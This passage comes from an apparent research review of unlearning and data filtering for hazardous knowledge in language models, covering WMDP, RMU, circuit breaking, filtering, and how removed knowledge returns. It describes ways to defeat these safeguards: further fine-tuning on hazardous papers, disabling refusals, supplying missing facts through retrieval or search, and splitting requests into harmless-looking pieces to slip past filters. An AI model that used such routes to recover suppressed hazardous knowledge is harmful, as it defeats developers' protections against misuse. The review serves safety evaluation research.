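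Calderon and colleagues also found that models were worse at reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could pick it from a list. This may be why reasoning made so little difference to knowledge in the multiple-choice studies, since seeing the options already makes the answer easier to recall.

Training can strengthen the effect. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that telling reasoning models to think step by step improved their recall but not their mathematics, presumably because they already reasoned well about mathematics. Ma and Hewitt then trained the models' reasoning on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, and performance on TriviaQA rose by 9.9 percent. Performance also rose on four other benchmarks, by amounts ranging from 4.2 percent on Natural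 Questions to 0.6 percent on SimpleQA, a difficult set of short factual questions. Because the gain on SimpleQA is so small, much of the improvement may be specific to questions like those used in training.

The distinction between storing a fact and recalling it is among the most useful of these distinctions for hazard evaluation. After a developer tries to remove knowledge from a model, a low closed-book score could mean that the facts are gone or that the model now needs more time or a better cue to produce them. A test that allows only an immediate answer can't distinguish the two.

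### Editing the weights

In the most direct experiment, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited OLMo-2 7B, whose training data are public, to remove the weights it uses to recite memorised text. Their method uses the curvature of the loss. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and its curvature in a given direction measures how sharply it rises when the weights move that way.

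A direction that the model uses to recite one passage matters a great deal for that passage and hardly at all for others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its curvature is 100 for one passage in a thousand and 0 for the rest, for an average of 0.1. A direction that the model uses a little for every passage, with a curvature of 5 each time, averages 5. Deleting the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove recitation and keep the skills that the model uses on many texts.

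To do this, Merullo and colleagues wrote each table of weights W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

Here vⱼ is a pattern in the numbers that enter the layer, uᵢ is a pattern in the error signal at its output, and Cᵢⱼ is the strength with which the weights connect them. The average curvature of a piece is approximately λᵢμⱼ, where λᵢ and μⱼ measure how strongly uᵢ and vⱼ appear when the model processes ordinary text. In three of the model's later layers, the researchers kept enough of the pieces with the largest products to make up 60 percent of the total, and deleted the rest.

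| Test | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training passages exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| PopQA (facts, closed-book) | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| TriviaQA, open-book | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| School science questions with the key fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

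Unlike the factor analyses, TriviaQA allows a comparison of the same questions with and without the relevant text. The edit lowered the model's score by 13 points when it had to recall the answer and by 4 points when the text was provided. The losses were largest for rare facts. Accuracy at naming the heads of companies fell by 78 percent, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city barely changed.

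The fall in mathematics performance does not fit a simple division between knowledge and reasoning. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised arithmetic problems, or that precise calculation may need weights that few other tasks use. In either case, the edit separated narrowly used weights from widely used ones, and mathematics, a multi-step skill, relied on the narrowly used weights, as factual recall did.

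This experiment comes closest to what hazard evaluation needs, but the edit did not target knowledge of any particular field. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the biology score fell only from 47.8 to 45.3 percent, so most of what the model knew about biology evidently remained. Answering a trivia question from a page that contains the answer also requires little reasoning. The researchers do not claim to have removed the memorised text completely, and they expect further training could bring some of it back.

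### A one-sided separation

None of these experiments shows a double dissociation. The weight edit provides one half, since it harmed recall and left logical reasoning intact. The other half would be an intervention that harms reasoning and leaves recall intact. Switching off written reasoning lowers models' scores by 19 points in mathematics and not at all in history, but it does not qualify because it also harms recall when questions have no answer options.

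Another editing method, which Merullo and colleagues used for comparison, came closer to the reverse pattern. It preserved 98 percent of the model's closed-book score on TriviaQA but only 93 percent of its score on BIG-Bench Hard. However, it severely damaged recall of another set of facts. The edited model also sometimes wrote the word "measure" over and over, so its lower reasoning scores may reflect broken output more than lost ability.

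Recall therefore seems to depend on reasoning more than reasoning depends on recall. Models reason about a supplied text almost as well without stored facts about the people and places in it, but they often need reasoning, or at least extra computation, to recall what they have stored. Damaging a model's reasoning would probably harm its recall too, whereas removing facts can leave much of its reasoning intact. The worry about removing hazardous knowledge requires only that reasoning can survive the loss of facts, which is also compatible with a strong general factor across models.

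It is less certain how far this extends to a specialist field. If the field's practical skills depend on weights that few other tasks use, as arithmetic does, an edit that removes the field's facts could also remove those skills. None of these experiments removed a model's knowledge of a whole field and then tested how well the model reasoned about that field's texts.

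## Removing hazardous knowledge and measuring what is gone

Developers can use unlearning to remove a model's knowledge of a whole field after training, or they can keep the model from acquiring it during training. Either way, they need to measure how much the model still knows. For hazardous knowledge, researchers have mostly used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark.

### What WMDP covers

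*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The Center for AI Safety's launch announcement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives a total of 4,157 because the first release was larger. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

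The WMDP benchmark divides each field into three levels. General science, such as how cells produce energy, should stay in a model. The most dangerous material, such as instructions for a weapon, can't appear in a public test. The benchmark's questions cover the expert knowledge in between, which is a precursor to the dangerous material, closely related to it, or a component of it. A precursor might be a technique that someone must master before attempting the dangerous step.

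To test how well this middle level stands in for the top one, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. But the withheld questions had the same writers and format as the public ones, so the test shows that unlearning extends to somewhat more sensitive facts, but not whether it extends to practical skill.

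WMDP does not cover nuclear or radiological weapons. It also mostly avoids defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety, because removing it would make a model less useful to people preventing harm. Most importantly, WMDP does not test planning. Li and colleagues expected a model with a low score to lack the knowledge it would need to help with misuse, but noted that one with a high score might still be unable to combine its knowledge into a sequence of steps. That possibility was more reassuring in 2024 than it is now, when models can carry out long tasks on their own.

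The benchmark tests more than stored facts. About 44 percent of the cybersecurity questions require the model to interpret machine code, program functions or network traffic. A model that gets these wrong may have lost a skill as well as some facts.

### How RMU changes a model

RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with the benchmark, works on a model's activations. It trains the model to produce useless activations when it reads hazardous text and its usual ones when it reads anything else. The training minimises

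loss = average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² over hazardous text + α × average of ‖h_new − h_old‖² over ordinary text

- h_new is the list of activations that the altered model produces for a token at one chosen layer.
- h_old is the list that the original model produces for the same token.
- u is a random direction, which stays fixed throughout training, and c sets how far the activations should move along it.
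- α sets how much weight the training gives to preserving normal behaviour. For Zephyr-7B it was 1,200.

The first term pulls the activations for hazardous text towards large, meaningless values that later layers can't use. The second term penalises any change to the activations for ordinary text. Training updates only the chosen layer and the two before it.

Li and colleagues took their hazardous text from the biology papers that the experts had used to write their questions, and from passages on offensive cybersecurity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They used Wikipedia as the ordinary text instead of the harmless biology and computing texts they had also collected, because the method worked better when the hazardous and ordinary texts were very different. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the damage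 to general ability.

The first version of the method, CUT, pushed activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding of the subject. Further tests showed that the improvement came from making the activations larger, whatever their direction, so RMU uses a random direction. RMU therefore doesn't make a model answer as a novice would. After RMU, the larger model Yi-34B answered a hard virology question by repeating a few words over and over, much as the model in the Al-Kuwaiti experiment did, whereas a novice would give a vague or mistaken answer.

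### Results from 2024 and 2026

Li and colleagues counted unlearning as successful if a model's WMDP score fell towards 25 percent, the level of blind guessing, while its MMLU score stayed the same. The table gives percentages before and after RMU.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
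| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU, college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU, computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

This was a large improvement on earlier methods. The best of three alternatives reduced Zephyr-7B's WMDP biology score only to 43.8 percent, and it lowered the model's MMLU score by 7 points.

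The overall MMLU score hides most of the damage to neighbouring subjects, because virology and computer security are only two of its many subjects. The damage looks worse after a correction for guessing. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so

*k* = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

By this estimate, Zephyr-7B's knowledge of the WMDP biology answers fell from 52 percent to 8 percent, and its knowledge of introductory virology fell from 37 percent to 1 percent. The model lost a larger share of the virology, which it was supposed to keep, than of the proxy knowledge targeted for removal. Possible faults in the MMLU virology questions would not explain such a large fall.

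Li and colleagues also released harmless practice tasks, in which a model has to forget economics, law or physics while keeping its other knowledge. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) reports results on the economics task. The method looks for a model's claims that trusted sources don't support, traces them to particular neurons and turns those neurons down. The altered model scored 14.2 percent on economics and 57.2 percent on MMLU overall. Li and colleagues chose the practice subjects because they are fairly separate from the rest of MMLU, and virology is not separate from biology in this way, so these figures do not show how far unlearning of hazardous knowledge has advanced since 2024.

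### Suppression and removal

A low score can mean that the method has removed the knowledge from the weights, or that it has only suppressed it, so that the knowledge is still there but no longer reaches the model's answers. If the knowledge has been removed, the model should behave like one that never learned the subject. In either case, the model could score about 25 percent on a four-option multiple-choice test.

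Li and colleagues tried to determine whether RMU had removed the knowledge or only hidden it. They trained simple classifiers to pick the right answers from the altered models' activations, using half of the questions for training and half for testing. At every layer, the classifiers did only slightly better than chance, and Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does more than hide knowledge superficially. But they also wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers. The other layers kept their original weights and any knowledge those weights held. The classifiers could have missed that knowledge because the activations were scrambled from the changed layers onwards, and in earlier layers the model may not yet have retrieved an answer.

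Researchers have since recovered much of the supposedly unlearned knowledge from models altered by RMU and several other methods, so those methods had suppressed at least part of it rather than removed it. Zhang and colleagues' method suppresses knowledge by design, because it leaves all the original weights unchanged and only reduces the activity of some neurons.

This kind of suppression differs from refusal. One test used a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct altered by a variant of RMU. Switching off the model's refusals cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 98 percent to zero but did not raise its WMDP biology score, so the unlearning had blocked the answers in some other way.

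Whether suppression is good enough depends on who has the weights. Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for companies that keep their weights private and apply unlearning just before they offer a model to the public. Users of such a model see only its output, so they gain little from knowledge that never appears there. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU does not stop people from restoring the knowledge once the weights are public.

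### Filtering out tokens

Keeping the knowledge out during training avoids hidden leftovers, at least for material that the filter catches. Rathi and Radford tested this on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small have no dangerous abilities to measure, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous field and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. A classifier marked the medical tokens in a large collection of educational web pages. In one version, these tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In a stricter version, a placeholder replaced them.

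Rathi and Radford expressed the effect as a slowdown in training. They calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's loss on medical text. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model with the stricter token filter, it was about 1/7,000 of the computation used to train the filtered model. With a filter that dropped whole documents, it was about 1/30.

These ratios overstate the difference in knowledge, because loss falls slowly as computation increases. If ten times the computation lowered the loss by 11 percent, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss a little over 50 percent higher, and a 30-fold slowdown one just under 20 percent higher.

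The loss in ability also showed up on two sets of medical exam questions, where the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on other subjects. When the models answered common health questions in their own words, another language model judged the token-filtered models' answers correct far less often than the unfiltered model's. The difference is 10 times in the paper's text and up to 20 times in a chart caption.

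Some of the answers were fluent but false, as expected from a model never trained on medicine. Others broke down, including one that first called bone cysts a type of bacteria and then repeated the word "bacteria". Garbled text is therefore not a reliable sign of suppressed knowledge.

Rathi and Radford tested filters that removed between 3 and 50 percent of tokens, using models with 521 million parameters. For any given loss on medical text, token filtering hurt performance on biology less than document filtering did. But filters that removed more text made the models worse at everything. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens, and adding even a few random errors to the labels made filtering much less effective.

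A filtered model can still learn how to respond to questions in the missing field. After training to refuse medical questions, the model with the stricter token filter refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more questions on other topics. The document-filtered model refused non-medical questions almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier finds text about medicine, which is not always the text that makes a model good at medicine. For example, a page on finding the cause of a failed experiment might teach a skill needed for medical research without containing any medical terms, and this kind of filter would leave it in.

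### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filters miss some hazardous documents and flag some harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biology classifier built by O'Brien and colleagues, which caught 98 percent of hazardous documents, although only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Shilov and colleagues tried to reduce the harm from such errors by training on all the text but storing the unwanted knowledge in a few of the model's weights, which they could delete afterwards. To do this, they treated three groups of text differently.

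- Text that the classifier confidently assigns to the unwanted field changes only the reserved weights.
- For text that clearly belongs elsewhere, the reserved weights are off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- All other text trains the whole model in the ordinary way.

At the end of training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

The method can work even on unwanted text that the classifier has missed. For example, once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in biology, the model relies on them heavily when it processes an unlabelled page of biology, so training on that page mostly changes those weights. Shilov and colleagues observed this effect in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge.

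One run left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is the ratio of these two numbers, or about 0.7 percent. A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 100 percent by definition. Leakage stayed at or below 2 percent with up to 40 percent of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

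A more realistic test used English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Their 254-million-parameter model was worse at biology than either filtered model. On the three neighbouring subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one. It also learned everything else more slowly, which was equivalent to wasting 5 or 6 percent of the computation (the paper gives both figures).

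All the evidence comes from loss measurements, because the models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP. Deleting weights may make a model assign almost no probability to biological words, which raises the loss even if the model retains its knowledge of the subject. Shilov and colleagues therefore let each model's overall probability for each word readjust before they measured its loss. They also checked that the increase in loss was spread over many words rather than caused by a few extreme ones. Neither step shows whether the model could carry out a practical task in biology.

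### Filtering viral proteins

Protein models are trained on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of text. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins in the training data. They compared how well the models could fill in missing amino acids, predict the effects of mutations, and predict which parts of a protein touch despite being far apart in the sequence.

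At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects by 0.124 for viral proteins, and accuracy at predicting their contacts fell by 2.8 percentage points. On other proteins, the models filled in missing amino acids about as well as before, and the largest model improved by 0.6 points at predicting contacts. The models evidently learn little about other proteins from viral ones, whereas a language model probably learns a good deal about the rest of biology from virology texts.

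However, the effect was uneven. Most of the decline in the models' ability to fill in viral sequences came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had handled best. For some other families, predictions of mutation effects hardly changed. An average over a whole field can therefore suggest that filtering has worked even if it had little effect on the part that matters most. Narrower filters mainly affected the families they removed. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences between model sizes may be due to chance.

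The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was wider for larger models, as it was in Rathi and Radford's study. Maiwald and colleagues cite a July 2026 study by Roland and colleagues that found the same trend in language models with up to 5 billion parameters. But the filtered models also improved with size. From the smallest protein model to the largest, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models thus made about a third of the usual progress on viral proteins by learning from other proteins, though the true share could be from 13 to 60 percent. For hazard evaluation, a filtered model's ability matters more than its gap from an unfiltered one.

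### What multiple-choice scores can hide

Chance alone makes small differences between scores hard to interpret. On the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, blind guessing would give a score between about 22.6 and 27.4 percent 19 times out of 20. Zephyr-7B scored 31.2 percent after RMU, which is above that range, so the model probably retained some knowledge, or at least could rule out some wrong options.

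A model with no knowledge of economics should get about 25 percent of the questions right by guessing. A score well below that is not stronger evidence of missing knowledge than a score of 25 percent. The model altered by Zhang and colleagues got 14.2 percent. It may have been avoiding the right answers, which would require some information about which ones were right, or the method may have disrupted the way it answers, for example by making it favour one letter.

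The scoring method can also make a broken model look as if it has forgotten something. Li and colleagues counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D a model gave the highest probability as its answer to a WMDP question, rather than asking it to write one out. Even a model that can no longer write a sentence gets a score this way.

Six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each altered by a different unlearning method, scored between 26 and 35 percent on WMDP biology, down from 73 percent for the original model. One version also scored only 25 percent on MMLU, so it seemed to have lost nearly everything. Two others wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, although their MMLU scores of about 55 percent suggested that they were still usable. To detect such damage, Li and colleagues also tested models in conversation. Zephyr-7B scored 7.10 on that test after RMU, compared with 7.33 before, while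 one of the older unlearning methods reduced its score to 1.00.

Wang and colleagues removed the correct answer from the list of options and found that the list can also help a model. Rathi and Radford checked their results with a second format, which selects the answer whose wording the model finds most probable, and found a similar pattern. Their free-response test is stronger evidence because it gave the model no options.

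Multiple-choice scores can exaggerate recovery as well as removal. In two of the altered Llama models, the WMDP biology score later rose again, from 28 to 54 percent in one and from 34 to 58 percent in the other. By the formula for guessing, about 15 of the 54 points would be lucky guesses. The tester then read the models' explanations for a small sample of the answers that had changed. Only 40 percent of the explanations from the first model and 47 percent from the second supported the right answer. The others contradicted it, made no sense or were unrelated to it.

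Even when these models had answered a question correctly all along, only 60 to 63 percent of their explanations supported the answer. Another 30 to 37 percent were contradictory or incoherent, compared with about 7 percent for the original Llama model. Unlearning therefore caused much of the confusion by damaging the models' ability to explain their answers. A model damaged in this way may retain more knowledge than its explanations suggest, so we can't conclude that more than half of the recovery was false.

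## When the missing knowledge is supplied by retrieval

The model that had forgotten Al-Kuwaiti could give the author's name again once the prompt contained it. Web search can put such text in the prompt automatically. The protection gained by removing knowledge from a model then depends on whether a search can find the text, whether the model can follow it, and whether anything blocks it before it reaches the model.

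### The argument from "ununlearning"

Shumailov and colleagues call the return of removed knowledge through the prompt "ununlearning". The term also covers knowledge that the model never learned. In slightly simplified notation, they write the effect as

M(x) ≈ M′(prompt + x)

After knowledge of a subject is removed from a model, the model answers questions about that subject roughly as well as the original did, given a suitable prompt.

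Their paper is a short conceptual argument without experiments. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Even perfect removal leaves related knowledge in place, because developers want the model to keep helping with subjects such as school chemistry.
2. Language models can learn a new concept or task from a description in the prompt.
3. Someone who wants the removed knowledge has a description of it or can find one.
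4. A model can therefore act as if it had the knowledge, unless something filters what enters and leaves it.

Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge a limit to the second premise, since a description alone isn't always enough for a model to do a task perfectly. They mostly take the third premise for granted. They also restrict the argument to cases where a developer wants a model to be unable to do something, so the argument isn't an objection to unlearning for privacy.

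The conclusion is about what a model can do, but a hazard evaluation is about what a person can do with the model's help. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if the model can search for the information, a person could probably run the same search, so the model may add little. This is convincing for a single fact on a single page, but less so for a task that requires finding, understanding and combining dozens of technical papers, which a novice might be unable to do alone.

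### Models trained without the hazardous text

O'Brien and colleagues tested the argument on models that had never learned the material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Only the filtering of the training text differed between models, so it caused any difference in their abilities.

The filter began with a list of about 6,000 terms typical of the biology papers behind WMDP. More than 90 percent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The strong filter dropped every document with two or more, which removed 8.4 percent of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a short final stage. The weak filter was identical in the main stage, but in the final stage it used a classifier to review the flagged documents and dropped only 5.0 percent of the total. Running the classifier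 added less than 1 percent to the computation.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent on the WMDP biology questions, far above chance. Before measuring the effect, they therefore removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second version of 1,076 questions that leaves out the list of options and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability.

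The filtered models scored no better than chance without the list. When given the list, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than models protected by circuit breaking. Circuit breaking is applied after training and, much like RMU, scrambles a model's activations when it processes hazardous text. Filtering had little effect on performance in other subjects, though the strong filter slightly lowered MMLU scores.

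Filtering showed a larger advantage when the researchers trained the models further on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology papers. All the models improved, but the filtered ones still had less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking on its own failed after a small amount of this training. It also failed quickly when the extra training used ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not restore any of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

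O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that anyone able to do this much training could cheaply do more. They expect a shortage of good text to be the main obstacle, since expert material on real hazards is harder to collect than the proxy papers. They also tried teaching models false biology in addition to filtering. This had no clear benefit and often raised the proxy scores, perhaps because the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit weaknesses in the questions.

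### Giving the filtered models the text

To test retrieval, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the same collection of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. An expert should know the answer without the abstract, while a non-expert should find the question hard without it and trivial with it.

The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book version. On the open-book version, which put the abstract in the prompt, they scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights, but the models could still use those facts when the prompt supplied them.

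Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model lowered its open-book score, because the method disrupts any processing of the subject, wherever the information comes from. Circuit breaking is vulnerable to further training, though, while filtering holds up fairly well against further training but not against supplied text. None of the defences, alone or combined, held when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the text, as anyone who has downloaded the weights can do.

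The open-book test measures reading more than reasoning. Each question comes from a single abstract that contains the answer, and the answer is also among the options. O'Brien and colleagues compare the setup to a search that always returns the right passage and nothing misleading. A model could get full marks without being able to plan an experiment or notice that two papers disagree.

Even so, the filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the best results may come from combining stored knowledge with the text. If background knowledge helps a little on questions designed to be trivial, it could help much more on hard ones, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

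The models were also small and had not been trained to follow instructions. It is unclear how the results would change with size. Maiwald and colleagues cite evidence that filtering removes more closed-book knowledge from larger models, but larger models are also likely to make better use of a supplied text.

### Unlearned models with search tools

In 2026, researchers began testing models that decide for themselves when to search. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the unlearning method NPO to make three of Alibaba's Qwen models forget facts about famous people or the Harry Potter books. They then gave the models web search and local databases on the same subjects. The scores, out of 100, show how much of the correct answer's wording appeared in the model's reply.

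| Model and forgotten subject | Original, no tools | Unlearned, no tools | Original, with tools | Unlearned, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, famous people | 58.2 | 28.3 | 86.7 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, famous people | 49.3 | 35.1 | 67.6 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, famous people | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Harry Potter | 17.7 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, Harry Potter | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 |

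Unlearning lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 29.9 points when it had to rely on memory but by only 0.7 points when it had tools. An evaluator who looked only at the closed-book scores would have greatly overestimated the effect. The smallest model recovered less about Harry Potter, scoring 29.8 with tools compared with the original model's 43.3. Unlearning also tended to make models search more often when asked about the forgotten subjects.

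Chen and colleagues then trained the unlearned models not to look for the forgotten facts or reveal them, while rewarding them for using tools on other subjects. This lowered Qwen3-8B's score with tools on the forgotten facts from 86.0 to 33.8, and its score on related facts it was supposed to keep rose from 80.7 to 85.7. Like refusal training, this training changes what the model does with information rather than whether it can understand it, so anyone with the weights could probably undo it.

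*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparently opposite result, but its models were evidently bad at using the search tool. It tested two 8-billion-parameter models on facts about invented authors, using three unlearning methods and an offline search tool. Adding the tool lowered the average score on the forgotten facts from 29.7 to 12.9, and on the facts the models were supposed to keep from 34.9 to 17.3. With the tool, one of the models, Qwen3-8B, left between 24 and 58 percent of its answers blank, depending on the method and the set of facts.

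The paper is also inconsistent about what the tool could find. The main text describes searchable pages about all 200 authors, but a diagram caption indicates that the search pages never contained the forgotten fact. Lin and colleagues warn that the low scores on retained facts limit what anyone can conclude about recovery through tools.

Their more useful result is that the ranking of methods changed when the model had outside help. Of the three methods they tried on Qwen3-8B, KL left the lowest closed-book score on forgotten facts, meaning the score without outside help, at 16.8. With both search and a store of saved notes, the same model scored 36.9, the highest of the three. It almost never used the search tool, so either the notes contained the facts or they helped the model produce what its weights still held. A developer who chose the method with the lowest closed-book score would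 have picked the one that suppressed the facts least in the full system.

All these facts were harmless and easy to state, but Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested hazardous biology in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, with web browsing, to be as capable as possible on biological threat tasks, and it still did worse than OpenAI's o3. OpenAI reported filtering gpt-oss's training data, but there was no unfiltered version for comparison, so the result can't show how much the filter contributed or whether filtering holds up against search. Both models also date from 2025.

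### Finding the right page

O'Brien and colleagues supplied the right abstract every time, and Chen and colleagues included databases on the forgotten subjects. Outside such experiments, a search may return nothing useful. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) measured how much this matters by giving five open-weight models 346 harmful questions that Wikipedia articles could answer. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and had not been through unlearning.

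| Pages supplied with the question | Accurate answers, range across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 6–26% |
| Pages including the one with the answer | 41–91% |
| Pages on the same topic without the answer | 4–19% |
| Unrelated pages | 0–3% |

Pages on the right topic helped little unless one of them contained the answer. Three of the models were less accurate with on-topic pages that lacked the answer than with no pages, perhaps because they treated the pages as the only source they should use. The accuracy figures depend on whether the models were willing to answer as well as whether they could, but refusals clearly gave limited protection when the right page was supplied.

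In the same study, the models scored between 82 and 92 percent on harmless questions when they had the right evidence, but only 20 to 33 percent when they had limited evidence mixed with distracting passages.

Specialist literature is harder to search than Wikipedia. *A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation* (2026) describes a combustion science test with 436 questions and about 200,000 research articles to search. A simple retrieval system, which selects passages by their similarity to the question, reached at most 58 percent accuracy, against a theoretical ceiling of 87 percent. It failed to find the right source 56 percent of the time, and irrelevant passages lowered accuracy below what the model achieved without retrieval.

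A stronger agent can find a great deal that it doesn't remember. It can read the first results, change its search terms and try again. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) compares what leading search agents can answer with and without their tools. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4 without tools and gained 49.4 points from searching. MiniMax M2.5 scored higher without tools but gained only 28.5 points from searching.

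But neither agent had lost a whole field of knowledge. Knowing a field helps an agent choose search terms and recognise useful papers. Gu and colleagues found that even changing the names of people and places made a search tool less likely to find the right pages. A model trained without any virology might search the virology literature much less effectively than DeepSeek-V4-Pro searches for obscure facts, but none of these experiments tested this.

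### Following an unfamiliar text

The model also has to understand the page it retrieves. A sentence that states an author's name requires almost no background, but a research paper requires knowledge of the field's basic concepts and methods. Filtering that removed those basics could leave the model unable to follow the paper, but it would also make the model less useful for ordinary biology.

*CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn new material from a prompt and apply it. It contains 500 texts and 1,899 tasks, which are meant to require knowledge absent from the models' training data. The best model at the time, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent of the tasks. The contrast with the near-perfect scores on questions about Al-Kuwaiti suggests that finding a stated answer is far easier than learning a set of rules and using it correctly.

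This was a serious weakness in the second premise of the ununlearning argument when the benchmark appeared, but it may not remain one for long. GPT-5.1 is well behind the models of late 2026, the best of which have mastered the unfamiliar rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games. A safety case that relies on models being poor at learning from their prompts would need new tests for each generation of models.

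### Blocking the text on its way in or out

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that if a model can use whatever it reads, unlearning for safety needs continuous filtering of prompts and answers. They doubt that such filters can be complete, because a request's harmfulness can depend on context, and a person can supply the missing knowledge in several harmless-looking pieces. A malicious user can also learn from refusals which recipes are worth pursuing.

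A company that runs the model itself can also restrict the model's search tool. O'Brien and colleagues expect input filters to make attacks much less successful without stopping them all, so they think filtering training data is useful for private models too. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to any search engine or private collection of documents.

### When developers want the model to use the text

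In the Al-Kuwaiti experiment, Peng and colleagues wanted the model to go on using protected but harmless text. Their method, context-aware unlearning, minimises

J = −λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r + λ_c C

- L_f is the model's error on the facts it should forget. The minus sign means that training increases this error.
- L_r is its error on the facts it should keep.
- C measures how far its answers differ from the original model's when the prompt contains the forgotten fact.
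- The three λ values set how much each part counts.

Most unlearning methods use only the first two terms. Peng and colleagues argue that penalising the model for an answer can also suppress that answer when it appears in the prompt. UNDIAL, which trains the model towards new answers instead of only penalising the old ones, caused less of this suppression but was also less effective at making the model forget.

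When the fact was supplied, adding C to three methods raised the average score (out of 1) from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma-2B-IT and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen3-8B. Scores from memory changed by only about 0.02 and 0.03. The researchers could therefore control recall and the use of supplied text almost independently, at least for simple facts about invented authors. A developer removing hazardous knowledge would leave out C and might want the model to be worse at using supplied facts, which is the damage Peng and colleagues set out to repair.

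The choice also depends on who controls the prompt. Biologists have legitimate uses for much of the knowledge that filters remove, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company with a private model could connect it to a database of that knowledge for trusted users and not for others. With an open-weight model, the company cannot enforce that distinction.

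## When the missing knowledge is inferred or relearned

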